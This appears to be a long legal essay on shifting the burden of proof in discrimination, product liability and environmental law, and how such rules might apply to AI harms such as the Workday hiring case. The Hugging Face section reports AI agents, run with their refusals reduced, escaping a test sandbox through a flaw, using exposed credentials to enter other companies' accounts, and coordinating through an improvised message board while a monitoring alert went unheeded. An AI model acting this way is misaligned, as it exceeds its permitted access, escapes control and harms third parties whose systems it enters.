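With 20 applicants, the employer fails the four-fifths rule, although luck could easily account for the result. Hiring one more woman and one fewer man would have made the rates equal. With 20,000 applicants, the employer easily passes the rule, although something other than luck is probably holding women back. A company that uses screening software is likely to have many applicants, so the four-fifths rule could miss a small bias that affects many people. By contrast, the statistical test will detect differences too small to matter much if there are enough applicants, and it can miss serious discrimination if there are few.

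Neither measure shows why the difference exists. The men might have had more relevant experience, which is why *Wards Cove* required a comparison of qualified people. Both measures also leave out anyone whom a job advertisement discouraged from applying. And the total can look fair even when one step is not, for example if a test excludes too many women and the interviews that follow favour the women who remain. The U.S. Supreme Court has held that a balanced total is no defence if a particular practice within the process has a disparate impact.

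### When opacity itself shifts the burden

European courts have gone further than American ones in holding secrecy against the party responsible for it. In the *Danfoss* case (1989), a Danish union challenged a company that added individual supplements to basic pay. Men earned just under 7% more than women on average, but employees could not tell how the company calculated the supplements, so a woman could not identify the criterion that had disadvantaged her. The European Court of Justice held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its pay practice is not discriminatory.

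*Danfoss* still required figures, which a rejected job applicant rarely has. Galina Meister, an engineer of Russian origin, applied twice to a German company for a software job that matched her qualifications. The company rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation, and would not tell her anything about the person it hired. In *Meister* (2012), the same court held that EU law gave her no right to that information. But a national court could count an employer's refusal to disclose anything at all toward the evidence needed to presume discrimination, though the refusal would not necessarily be enough by itself.

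Article 18 of the EU's Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, makes the consequence more automatic. The directive requires employers to give applicants and workers certain information about pay, and requires larger ones to report on the pay gap between men and women. If a worker claims pay discrimination and the employer has not met these duties, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate, unless it proves that its breach was minor and clearly unintentional. Member states had until June 2026 to put the directive into national law.

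The worker must show progressively less under the three rules. The first requires a pay gap in an opaque system, the second requires other suggestive facts together with the employer's silence, and the third requires a breach of a disclosure duty. American law tends to rely on compulsory disclosure during a lawsuit, as the *Wards Cove* majority did, and European law has disclosure orders for injury claims. But a right to demand documents is of little use if the employer never created them. Article 18 gives employers a reason to create and publish them before anyone sues.

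A legislature could adapt Article 18 to frontier models quite easily. A large developer that fails to publish the risk summaries required by California's SB 53 can be fined. If someone later sued over harm involving the model, a legislature could also require that developer to prove that the model did not contribute to the harm. The trigger would be simple to check, because a court can usually tell whether a company published a document. The rule would do less about a developer that published a careless assessment on time.

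### The case against Workday

The largest test of these ideas on software is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software and received no offers. He argues that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed disparate impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use its software. She later let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. In June 2026 she again refused to dismiss claims against the company, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

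More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to reject proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which it thinks could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions. It also argues that the case concerns three separate features, which two companies built and trained on different data, and which each customer can configure or leave switched off.

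To belong to the age group, an applicant must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by the software, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. An applicant who receives a standard rejection email has no way of knowing whether it did. The evidence is in the records of Workday and its customers, so the dispute depends on what those records contain and how much of them the applicants have been able to obtain.

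Title VII's inseparability exception also does not apply to the age claim, which rests on the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Congress did not amend that act in the same way, so the applicants must still identify a specific practice, as *Wards Cove* required. An employer that relies on a reasonable factor other than age must prove that defense.

According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), the 15,000 claims would have to continue as individual lawsuits if Workday succeeds. Few applicants could afford the statistical analysis alone. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

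The federal government has withdrawn from most disparate impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. That September the EEOC told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The president cannot repeal a statute, so the 1991 Act's rule on burdens still applies and private plaintiffs can still sue, as Mobley has. But they can no longer count on a federal agency to investigate the employer at public expense. Some states have moved the other way. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

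### How far the comparison extends to AI

In discrimination law, the burden can shift before anyone has proved what happened inside a closed process. Green didn't have to prove a manager's motive first, and a worker challenging an employment test doesn't have to explain why it excludes more women. Lawmakers could similarly require an AI developer to respond to evidence about what its model does, without first requiring outsiders to explain how the model does it.

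Courts can accept a light first showing in these cases because they trust the inference behind it. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Burdine* that the four facts raise a presumption because such a rejection, "if otherwise unexplained", is more likely than not to involve discrimination. Judges based that belief on long experience of how employers behave, and nobody has comparable experience of frontier models. A simulated break-in might be followed by a real attack in most cases or in almost none, so a legislature that treated it as a prima facie case would be guessing.

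Another advantage of disparate impact cases is that the harm has already happened many times. If an employer makes 200 hiring decisions, there are 200 results to compare. Rare catastrophes don't provide that kind of data. A model with a 1% chance each year of helping to cause one would have about a 90% chance of running for ten years without incident, and its record would then look the same as a harmless model's. A rule that required a statistical pattern would shift the burden only after several disasters.

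Statistics are more useful for frequent, smaller harms from AI, such as biased screening, wrongful refusals of credit or routine fraud. A regulator might also count lesser events that could precede a catastrophe, such as attempts to use a model against water systems. The utilities could present those counts at a hearing, but the counts would be useful evidence only if serious attacks tend to follow a series of minor ones, and a capable attacker might succeed the first time.

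## Product liability and evidence that only the maker holds

A person injured by a product often faces the same difficulty as a rejected job applicant, because a company holds the evidence. The victim can describe the accident, but the maker has the designs, test results and records of earlier complaints. Courts began to make allowances for this long before anyone sold software.

### Accidents that suggest negligence

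In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a window above a dealer's shop in Liverpool and hit a man in the street. Witnesses saw the accident but could not explain it, and the trial court dismissed the claim because nobody had proved negligence. The Court of Exchequer reversed. Chief Baron Pollock thought it "preposterous" to expect the injured man to call witnesses from inside the warehouse. Barrels do not normally fall out of windows when people handle them carefully, and the dealer was the one who could give any innocent explanation.

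Lawyers call this reasoning *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It applies if an accident would not ordinarily happen without negligence and the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

The California Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a manufacturer in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944). A Coca-Cola bottle broke in the hand of Gladys Escola, a waitress, as she was putting it in a refrigerator. The bottling company no longer controlled the bottle, but the court held that the doctrine still applied if she showed that nobody had damaged the bottle since it left the company. The company described its inspections, but the jury was entitled to find them inadequate. Justice Traynor wanted to drop the negligence requirement, partly because a victim can hardly know the manufacturing process as well as the manufacturer does. The court adopted his approach, strict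 liability for defective products, in 1963.

In California, *res ipsa* now follows Thayer's theory and shifts only the burden of production. In many other states it merely allows the jury to infer negligence. In both cases, the inference rests on long experience, as it did in *Burdine*, and few kinds of AI accident have enough history to support it.

### Who has to defend a design

Every copy of an AI model has the same flaw, so complaints about AI are more often about design than about a single item that went wrong, such as a falling barrel or a weak bottle. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), the California Supreme Court made manufacturers defend their designs. Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on a building site when the load began to shift. He jumped off, and falling timber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising arms and other safety features.

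The court gave claimants two ways to prove a defective design. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or they can show that the design caused the injury, after which the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court specified that the manufacturer then bears the burden of persuasion, because the cost and feasibility of a safer design are "technical matters peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer".

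The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, took the opposite approach in its Third Restatement of product liability law (1998), which courts may follow or ignore. The Restatement usually requires the claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Expert testimony can be enough, and the claimant need not build a prototype. The Restatement also keeps a version of *res ipsa* for accidents that ordinarily result from a defect.

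Suppose the utility with the disabled pumping station argues that the model needed a stricter filter. The developer replies that such a filter would also have blocked many harmless coding requests, as Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 did. If the evidence on that trade-off is evenly balanced, the utility wins under *Barker* and loses under the Restatement. Under the Restatement, the utility would also need an expert who could test a different filter on the model, and the developer may be the only party able to run that test. Under both rules, the utility must still prove that the model contributed to the attack.

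In the United States, a claimant may first have to show that an AI model is a product. An article in Lawfare argues that the traditional line between products and services fits AI poorly, and proposes both review before sale and product liability suits afterwards. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot to proceed, but only for defects in the app, not for the ideas or expressions in its conversations.

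### The German rule on missing checks

German courts have also used the burden of proof to make manufacturers check their products. In 1968 the Federal Court of Justice decided a case about a contaminated vaccine that had given chickens the disease it was meant to prevent. The court held that once a claimant proves that a defective product caused damage, the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault.

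Twenty years later the court decided the case of a small child whose eyes were injured when a reusable lemonade bottle exploded. The bottle had a flaw, but nobody could tell whether it was there when the bottle left the plant or appeared later. The court held that a company refilling old bottles under pressure must check the condition of each one and remove any that are unsound. German lawyers call this a duty to secure findings (*Befundsicherungspflicht*). If the company fails to do so, it must prove that the flaw arose after the bottle left its control.

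The reversal is narrow, because the claimant still has to prove that the bottle was defective and caused the injury, and the duty covers only products especially prone to hidden dangers. But like the EU's pay transparency rules, the reversal applies even when a company never created the evidence. A similar rule for AI could require a developer that skipped a standard safety test to prove that its model did not have the alleged flaw when it was released.

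### Disclosure under the new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the 1985 product liability directive. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and treats the developer as a manufacturer. A claimant does not have to prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected, harmful behaviour.

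Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form and to compile new documents from existing records, but it cannot require new tests. A defendant that needs evidence to answer the claim can request disclosure from the claimant too.

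Article 10 leaves the claimant with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the causal link, but adds five rebuttable presumptions. (Some commentaries still use the article numbers of the 2022 draft, which are one lower.)

| What the claimant must establish | What the court then presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
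| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Whichever of them is likely |

A company has a strong reason to disclose evidence, because if it fails to, the court presumes that its product was defective. In *Meister*, by contrast, silence was only one of several facts to weigh. The presumption for breaking safety rules also applies when a product lacks a logging function that the law requires, so a company cannot benefit from selling a system that leaves no records. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, as Gladys Escola's did.

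The presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult matters most for AI. The directive's introductory text lists machine learning among the technologies that can make a case too complex to prove. The claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but does not have to prove that difficulty or explain how the AI system works.

The claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is "likely", a word the directive does not define. How much the presumption helps depends on the country's usual standard of proof. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that a program caused an injury. A German claimant would ordinarily lose, because a German judge must be convinced of the fact, so a presumption based on likelihood could change the result. An Irish claimant would already win under the usual standard of more likely than not, so the presumption would add little there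 unless the courts accepted a probability below 50% as likely.

Article 10 gives the defendant the right to rebut every presumption but does not specify how much evidence that takes. The introductory text describes the rule on excessive difficulty as a way to help claimants without reversing the burden of proof, which suggests that the defendant need not disprove the presumed fact. But German procedural law ordinarily requires a party to disprove a fact that a statute presumes, as Morgan's theory would. National courts could reach different results until the EU's Court of Justice settles the question.

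### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under Article 11's development-risk defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The manufacturer bears the burden of persuasion. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company's own engineers knew, so a developer cannot defend itself by showing that it failed to investigate.

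The defence may be less useful for AI than for medicines. The directive treats a product as within its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it, and the manufacturer can be judged on what was discoverable at any point in that period. A company that hosts its own model can usually update it at any time. If researchers published a method for finding a certain flaw one year after the model's release, the company would struggle to argue that the flaw was undiscoverable after that. Manufacturers can also normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they released the product, but not if the defect came from their own software updates or their failure to supply necessary ones.

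Countries can restrict the defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it entirely, and Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. Manufacturers in Finland will therefore bear the cost of dangers that nobody could have found.

### Which products and countries the rules cover

The rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text covered products released after that date, and the 1985 directive still covered those released before it, so neither covered products released on the day itself. The European Union closed this gap in May with a correction, *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). AI models already on sale before 9 December stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification, including one made through a software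 update, can turn a model into a new product.

Member states also have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. When Reed Smith surveyed them in late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Finland and Sweden had drafted tests that are easier to meet than "excessive difficulties". These may conflict with the directive, which generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

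A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so in a country that misses the deadline, an injured person could not enforce Article 10 directly against a company. The person could still ask the court to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, or seek compensation from the state.

The rules also exclude many victims. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or loss of data that they do not use for work. The water utility whose pumping station the attacker disabled could not have claimed, because it is not a natural person. The applicants suing Workday could not have claimed either, because the rules do not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination.

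A customer who fell ill because the water stopped could bring a claim, but would have difficulty proving that the model was defective. Under the directive, foreseeable use includes use that results from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and a cyberattack is not lawful. The customer would have a better claim against the maker of the pump controls if the attacker had exploited a flaw in them. Article 13 does not allow a manufacturer to reduce its liability on the ground that a third party also contributed to the damage.

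### A person injured by an AI product

Suppose a woman with diabetes in Lithuania buys an app in January 2027 that uses an AI model to recommend insulin doses. The app recommends ten times the right dose, and she has a seizure. Her screenshot and hospital records should be enough to make her claim plausible, so the court can order the company to disclose its logs, tests and complaints from other users. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the app is defective.

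She may not need the disclosure. A tenfold overdose probably counts as an obvious malfunction, and a seizure is a typical result of too much insulin, so the court could presume both the defect and the causal link. The company could still rebut those presumptions, for example with a log showing she typed in the wrong blood sugar reading. It could not avoid liability just by blaming an AI model it had licensed from another firm. If the licensed model was defective, she could also claim against its developer, as the manufacturer of a component.

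Her case would be harder if the dose was only 20% too high and she had skipped lunch. The error would not be obvious, and the seizure could have had another cause. If the company had since replaced the model, her expert might not be able to reproduce the recommendation. She could argue that proof was excessively difficult, but she would still have to show that a defect and a causal link were likely. Complaints from other users could be her best evidence, and only the company would have all of them.

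A general chatbot that gave her the same advice would raise a different problem, because information is not a product under the directive. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old law that a column telling readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes, did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that its advice is like the column. The claimant would reply that the software itself had malfunctioned by generating the wrong dose. In *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime*, the European Law Institute expects at least some consumer digital services to qualify as software that a company has placed on the market, which supports part of her case. It remains an open question whether harmful text is a malfunction or merely information.

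### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion shows how little these rules offer a company harmed by another company's AI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models but had not finished checking whether the intruder had reached customer data. It had recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and could reconstruct what had happened on its own systems, but it did not know which model was responsible.

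OpenAI had the missing evidence. It identified its models and disclosed that they had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services (OpenAI, 2026). One of the models was an internal research prototype that the company had never intended to release. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a technical report that OpenAI published in August disclosed that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the test did not need to stop. Hugging Face could not have discovered that decision from its own logs.

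Even if the intrusion had happened in 2027, Hugging Face could not have claimed compensation under the directive, because it is a company. Its losses would not qualify either, because the directive does not cover data used professionally or the financial cost of responding to an intrusion. A person with private files on the platform could claim if the agents had destroyed the files, but not if they had only copied them.

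The prototype may also fall outside the directive, which applies only to products that a company has placed on the market or put into service. OpenAI never put the prototype on the market, but "putting into service" includes a product's first commercial use in the EU, and the directive counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. Internal use in Europe could therefore qualify in some cases. A test that ran on computers in the United States probably would not, even if it damaged something in Europe. OpenAI would have to prove that it had not released the prototype, because Article 11 puts that burden on the manufacturer. The test also used GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, but with its refusals reduced, so OpenAI could argue that this version was not the product it sold.

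Hugging Face could instead sue for negligence in the United States and rely on *res ipsa loquitur*. OpenAI controlled the models, the sandbox and the decision to turn off the filters. But the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, and a court might not accept that such an escape ordinarily requires negligence. The June alert would be stronger evidence, because it suggests that OpenAI had a chance to stop the test.

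Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that courts should not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in AI research. It proposes strict liability for testing and using advanced AI, which it would treat as an ultrahazardous activity. Hugging Face would then have to prove only that OpenAI's models caused its losses, and OpenAI has in substance admitted that they did. The rule would be much less helpful to a victim who could not identify the model that caused the harm.

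The lawsuit actually filed against OpenAI relies on a different law, California's computer crime statute. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, filed it in San Francisco on 29 September. It asks the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

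The nonprofit also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. The section, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), prevents a developer, modifier or user of AI from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This removes one defence but does not shift the burden of proof, and the developer can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" gained access to Hugging Face's systems or caused the access, and OpenAI can reply that nobody at the company knew where the agents were going. The June alert may not be enough to prove otherwise, because it concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network.

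### Attempts to fill the gap

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 alongside the product liability reform, could have helped companies as well as individuals. It was based on fault (Future of Life Institute, 2023). A claimant would have had to prove that the defendant was at fault, that the fault had probably influenced the AI system's behaviour, and that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, had caused the damage. The court would then have presumed the link between the fault and the system's behaviour, which is the hardest part to prove when a model is opaque.

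Hugging Face could have used that presumption if it had first shown that OpenAI was careless, for example by continuing the test after the June alert. But the proposal's special rules on disclosure covered only AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software for hiring or credit decisions. They probably would not have covered a research prototype for a hacking test. The Future of Life Institute wanted strict liability for general-purpose AI instead, partly because developers know much more than claimants and courts.

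In 2025 the Commission withdrew the proposal, aiming to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The agent incidents revived the argument, and in October 2026 the centrist parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, disagreed about it in the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger and asked for a liability law that also covered development and testing. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook.

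Kokalari's answer is incomplete, because the AI Act lets regulators fine a developer but does not give victims a right to compensation. The Act can help victims indirectly, because a court may presume a defect under Article 10 if a product breaches the Act's safety requirements. But Kokalari led the Parliament's work on a package that delayed a core part of the Act, and claimants cannot rely on a requirement that does not yet apply. Not everyone in the centre-right shares her view. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute counts Axel Voss, a German member of the same political group, among those who see gaps in the law.

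Van Sparrentak's proposal would come closest to covering the Hugging Face case, if companies could claim under it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such liability might lead developers to test more or to test less.

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, states and the U.S. Attorney General sue developers in federal court. That would settle the dispute over whether a model is a product, but claimants would still have to prove their case. They could use U.S. pretrial discovery rules, which are generally broader than Europe's.

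Several senators from both parties have since gone further, pushing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. In criminal cases, courts could not use most of the methods that help injured claimants, because the Constitution does not allow a presumption to shift the prosecution's burden to the defendant. But prosecutors can use search warrants and grand jury subpoenas to obtain a developer's records before bringing charges, while a private claimant usually has to sue first.

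## Environmental law and proof before harm occurs

Liability law mostly applies after an injury. Environmental regulators often have to decide before a factory is built or a new chemical's effects have had time to appear. Many of them apply the precautionary principle, which began in West German environmental policy in the 1970s and spread through treaties over the next two decades. The term refers to two quite different rules, only one of which shifts the burden of proof.

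### The weak and strong principles

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains the weak version of the precautionary principle. Under it, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A government that wants to restrict a chemical must still make a case for the restriction, and can still decline to act because the measure would cost too much.

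The strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others, convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". SEHN explained that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". Campaigners had long complained that the public had to prove danger. An appendix from California's environmental agency (CalEPA, 2003) contains a typical version of this complaint, that risky activities and their products are "considered innocent until proven guilty".

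The Wingspread rule is also much broader than Rio's. It applies to any threat of harm, including small and reversible ones, and does not mention cost or set a standard of proof. Nobody could prove that a kitchen knife is harmless, for example. The participants probably did not mean to ban such products, since they also wanted decision-makers to examine every alternative, including doing nothing. But a court could not apply their statement without first deciding how large a threat triggers the rule and how much proof of safety satisfies it.

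### The phone antennas in *Telstra*

An Australian court answered both questions in a dispute over mobile phone antennas. The phone company Telstra wanted to put two antennas on the roof of the recreation club in Cheltenham, a Sydney suburb with poor reception. Some residents feared that the radiation would make them ill. *Getting connected with the precautionary principle* (Bateman and Cashmere, 2006) reports that the council refused permission against its own officers' advice. Telstra appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, which could decide the application afresh.

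In *Telstra v Hornsby* (2006), Chief Judge Brian Preston held that the burden of proof shifts only when there is both a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and considerable scientific uncertainty about that threat. The decision-maker must then assume the threat is real unless the proponent shows that it does not exist or is negligible.

The judge later explained the test in a lecture (Preston, 2017, *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle*). A court assesses how serious a threat is by looking at factors such as how far the damage could spread, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. The threat also needs "reasonable scientific plausibility". It can be purely theoretical, and only a minority of scientists need to accept it, but it must come from a rigorous hypothesis rather than a hunch. The uncertainty condition excludes cases where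 scientists are fairly sure that a project will do serious damage, because the authorities should simply prevent that damage and don't need a special rule for doubtful threats.

Telstra never had to carry the burden of proof. Its own expert and a court-appointed expert both testified that the antennas "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect", while the council relied mainly on residents who were not experts. The emissions also complied with the public health standard, according to a case summary by the UN's environment programme (UNEP, 2006). The first condition was therefore not met, and Telstra got its permission.

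Preston calls the burden that shifts to the proponent an "evidentiary burden", a term many lawyers use for the burden of production. But it is a burden of persuasion, because a proponent that fails to prove the threat absent or negligible loses on that point, and the decision-maker must then assume the damage will happen. The proponent can still win the case, since the decision-maker weighs the assumed damage against other factors, including social and economic ones.

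The legal scholar Jacqueline Peel objects that the test's requirement of scientific plausibility excludes the unexpected harms that made people want a precautionary principle. Preston replies in the lecture that without the requirement, anyone could block a project by alleging a danger, and that the only precaution against an implausible threat would be a blanket ban. Each identifies a real problem with the other's rule. Peel also considers it too stark to assume that an uncertain harm is certain. Preston's answer is more convincing here, since the proponent need not prove that the risk is zero and may be able to go ahead with proportionate safeguards.

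### The *Telstra* test and an AI release

Suppose the hearing officer in the water utilities' case applied this legal test. The threat of serious damage is plausible because an attack on the pumps could leave a city without water, and the simulated break-in gives that fear an experimental basis. There is also considerable uncertainty because the two competent tests conflict. The developer must therefore show that the model gives attackers no more than negligible help, and the developer cannot do so when the evidence is evenly balanced.

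The officer would then assume that the model helps attackers, but could still allow the release if the model's value to defenders outweighed the assumed damage. In his judgment, Preston favours measures in proportion to the threat, including adaptive management, in which a project starts with a margin for error and the authorities adjust it as evidence comes in. The officer might allow a monitored release to vetted users and widen it later. If the developer planned to publish the model's weights, the officer could reasonably be stricter, because nobody can recall the copies.

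Catastrophes from AI systems with unintended aims would be harder to classify. Narayanan and Kapoor regard them as speculative, but such catastrophes would probably still count as a threat under Preston's test, because a number of scientists take them seriously and have worked out how they could happen. Australian courts disagree about how likely a threat must be. A South Australian court took "threat" to mean a likelihood or probability, while the Supreme Court of Victoria accepted any risk that is not "far-fetched or fanciful", even an extremely unlikely one. For rare catastrophes, the burden might never shift under the South Australian reading but would shift quite often under the Victorian one.

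A developer would also lack Telstra's easiest defence, which was that it could show its antennas complied with an official exposure standard. Other phone companies have won similar cases because their emissions were well below the limit. No comparable standard specifies how much help to attackers is acceptable. Without one, "negligible" is also hard to define, since a 1 in 10,000 chance of a rash is negligible but the same chance of an epidemic may not be.

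### Tanneries in India and pulp mills in Uruguay

In *Vellore Citizens Welfare Forum v. Union of India* (1996), the Supreme Court of India shifted the burden of proof without setting conditions like Preston's. Tanneries in Tamil Nadu had discharged untreated waste that polluted a river, drinking water and farmland. The court declared the precautionary principle part of Indian law, although no statute contained it, and held that a developer or industrialist must show that an activity is "environmentally benign".

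The pollution was not in serious doubt, so the tanneries would have lost whoever had the burden of proof. The court had to define the rule more carefully in 2000, when it decided a dispute over the Narmada dam. The majority limited the reversed burden to cases where the extent of the damage is unknown, such as those over polluting factories. It did not apply the rule to the dam because it thought the effects of dams were well known.

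The International Court of Justice, by contrast, declined to reverse the burden of proof in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Argentina complained that a mill on the Uruguayan bank was polluting the river that forms their border. It argued that their 1975 treaty took a precautionary approach and therefore required Uruguay to prove the mill harmless, or at least placed the burden equally on both countries. The Court accepted that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the treaty but held that whoever asserts a fact must still prove it. It added that a respondent should co-operate by providing evidence in its possession.

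The burden of proof mattered to the outcome. The Court ruled that Uruguay had failed to notify and consult Argentina properly, but on the pollution claim it found "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had acted without due diligence (quoted in Cariboni 2010, *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*). Lawyers still disagree about what the precautionary principle requires between states. *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof* (Ambrus 2012) treats a shift in the burden as one interpretation among several. In his *Separate opinion*, Judge Cançado Trindade regretted that the Court had not dwelt on the principle at all and wrote that its reasons "escape my comprehension".

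The Indian court was protecting citizens' constitutional rights against companies it could order to close, while the International Court was applying a treaty between two equal states. The treaty did not mention reversing the burden of proof. A country that complained that an AI model from another country endangered its water supply would probably have to prove it, although it could ask the other government to hand over what it knew. Governments that wanted a different rule for AI would have to write it into a treaty.

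### Leaded petrol and benzene

American courts have mostly argued about how much an agency must show before it acts. In the 1970s about 90% of American petrol contained lead, which made engines more efficient. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut petrol's lead content in steps over five years.

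Harm from leaded exhaust was hard to prove because people also absorbed lead from food, and children from old paint, and researchers could hardly tell these sources apart once the lead was in the blood. The manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, and that the harm had to come from their additives alone. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments by five votes to four. It reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town without ever reaching it, so a law about endangerment lets an agency act before anyone is hurt. The EPA had found "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children, and the court held that this was enough. Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* took the close vote and the judges' deep differences as a sign of how difficult courts found such cases.

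Four years later the U.S. Supreme Court decided the *Benzene* case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the workplace limit for airborne benzene, a cause of leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to one. The evidence of harm even at the old limit was "sketchy at best", according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980). OSHA relied instead on a general policy for substances that cause cancer, presuming that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise and setting the limit as low as companies could manage.

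The Court struck down the new limit, though no single opinion had a majority. The lead opinion held that OSHA had no power to put this burden on industry and had to show that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not presented a significant risk. As rough guides, the opinion said that a one in a billion chance of dying from a glass of chlorinated water would not be significant, but a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might be.

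Both decisions put the burden on the agency and required it to find a significant risk. But the EPA had assessed the evidence on lead and made a judgment about it, while OSHA had relied on a presumption instead of making a finding. The *Benzene* opinion allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions that erred towards overprotection, if reputable scientists supported them. OSHA then estimated the risk and adopted the limit of one part per million in 1987.

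The *Benzene* case suggests that a regulator could not presume that any AI model with some hacking ability is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, unless Congress authorised that presumption. A regulator empowered only to act against models that "endanger" the public could act before the first attack, as in *Ethyl*, but might well lose in court if the evidence was evenly balanced. The *Ethyl* majority also gave the EPA's interpretation of the statute "great deference". In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what such statutes mean, so a regulator is unlikely to get the same deference today.

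### When an agency needs evidence to get evidence

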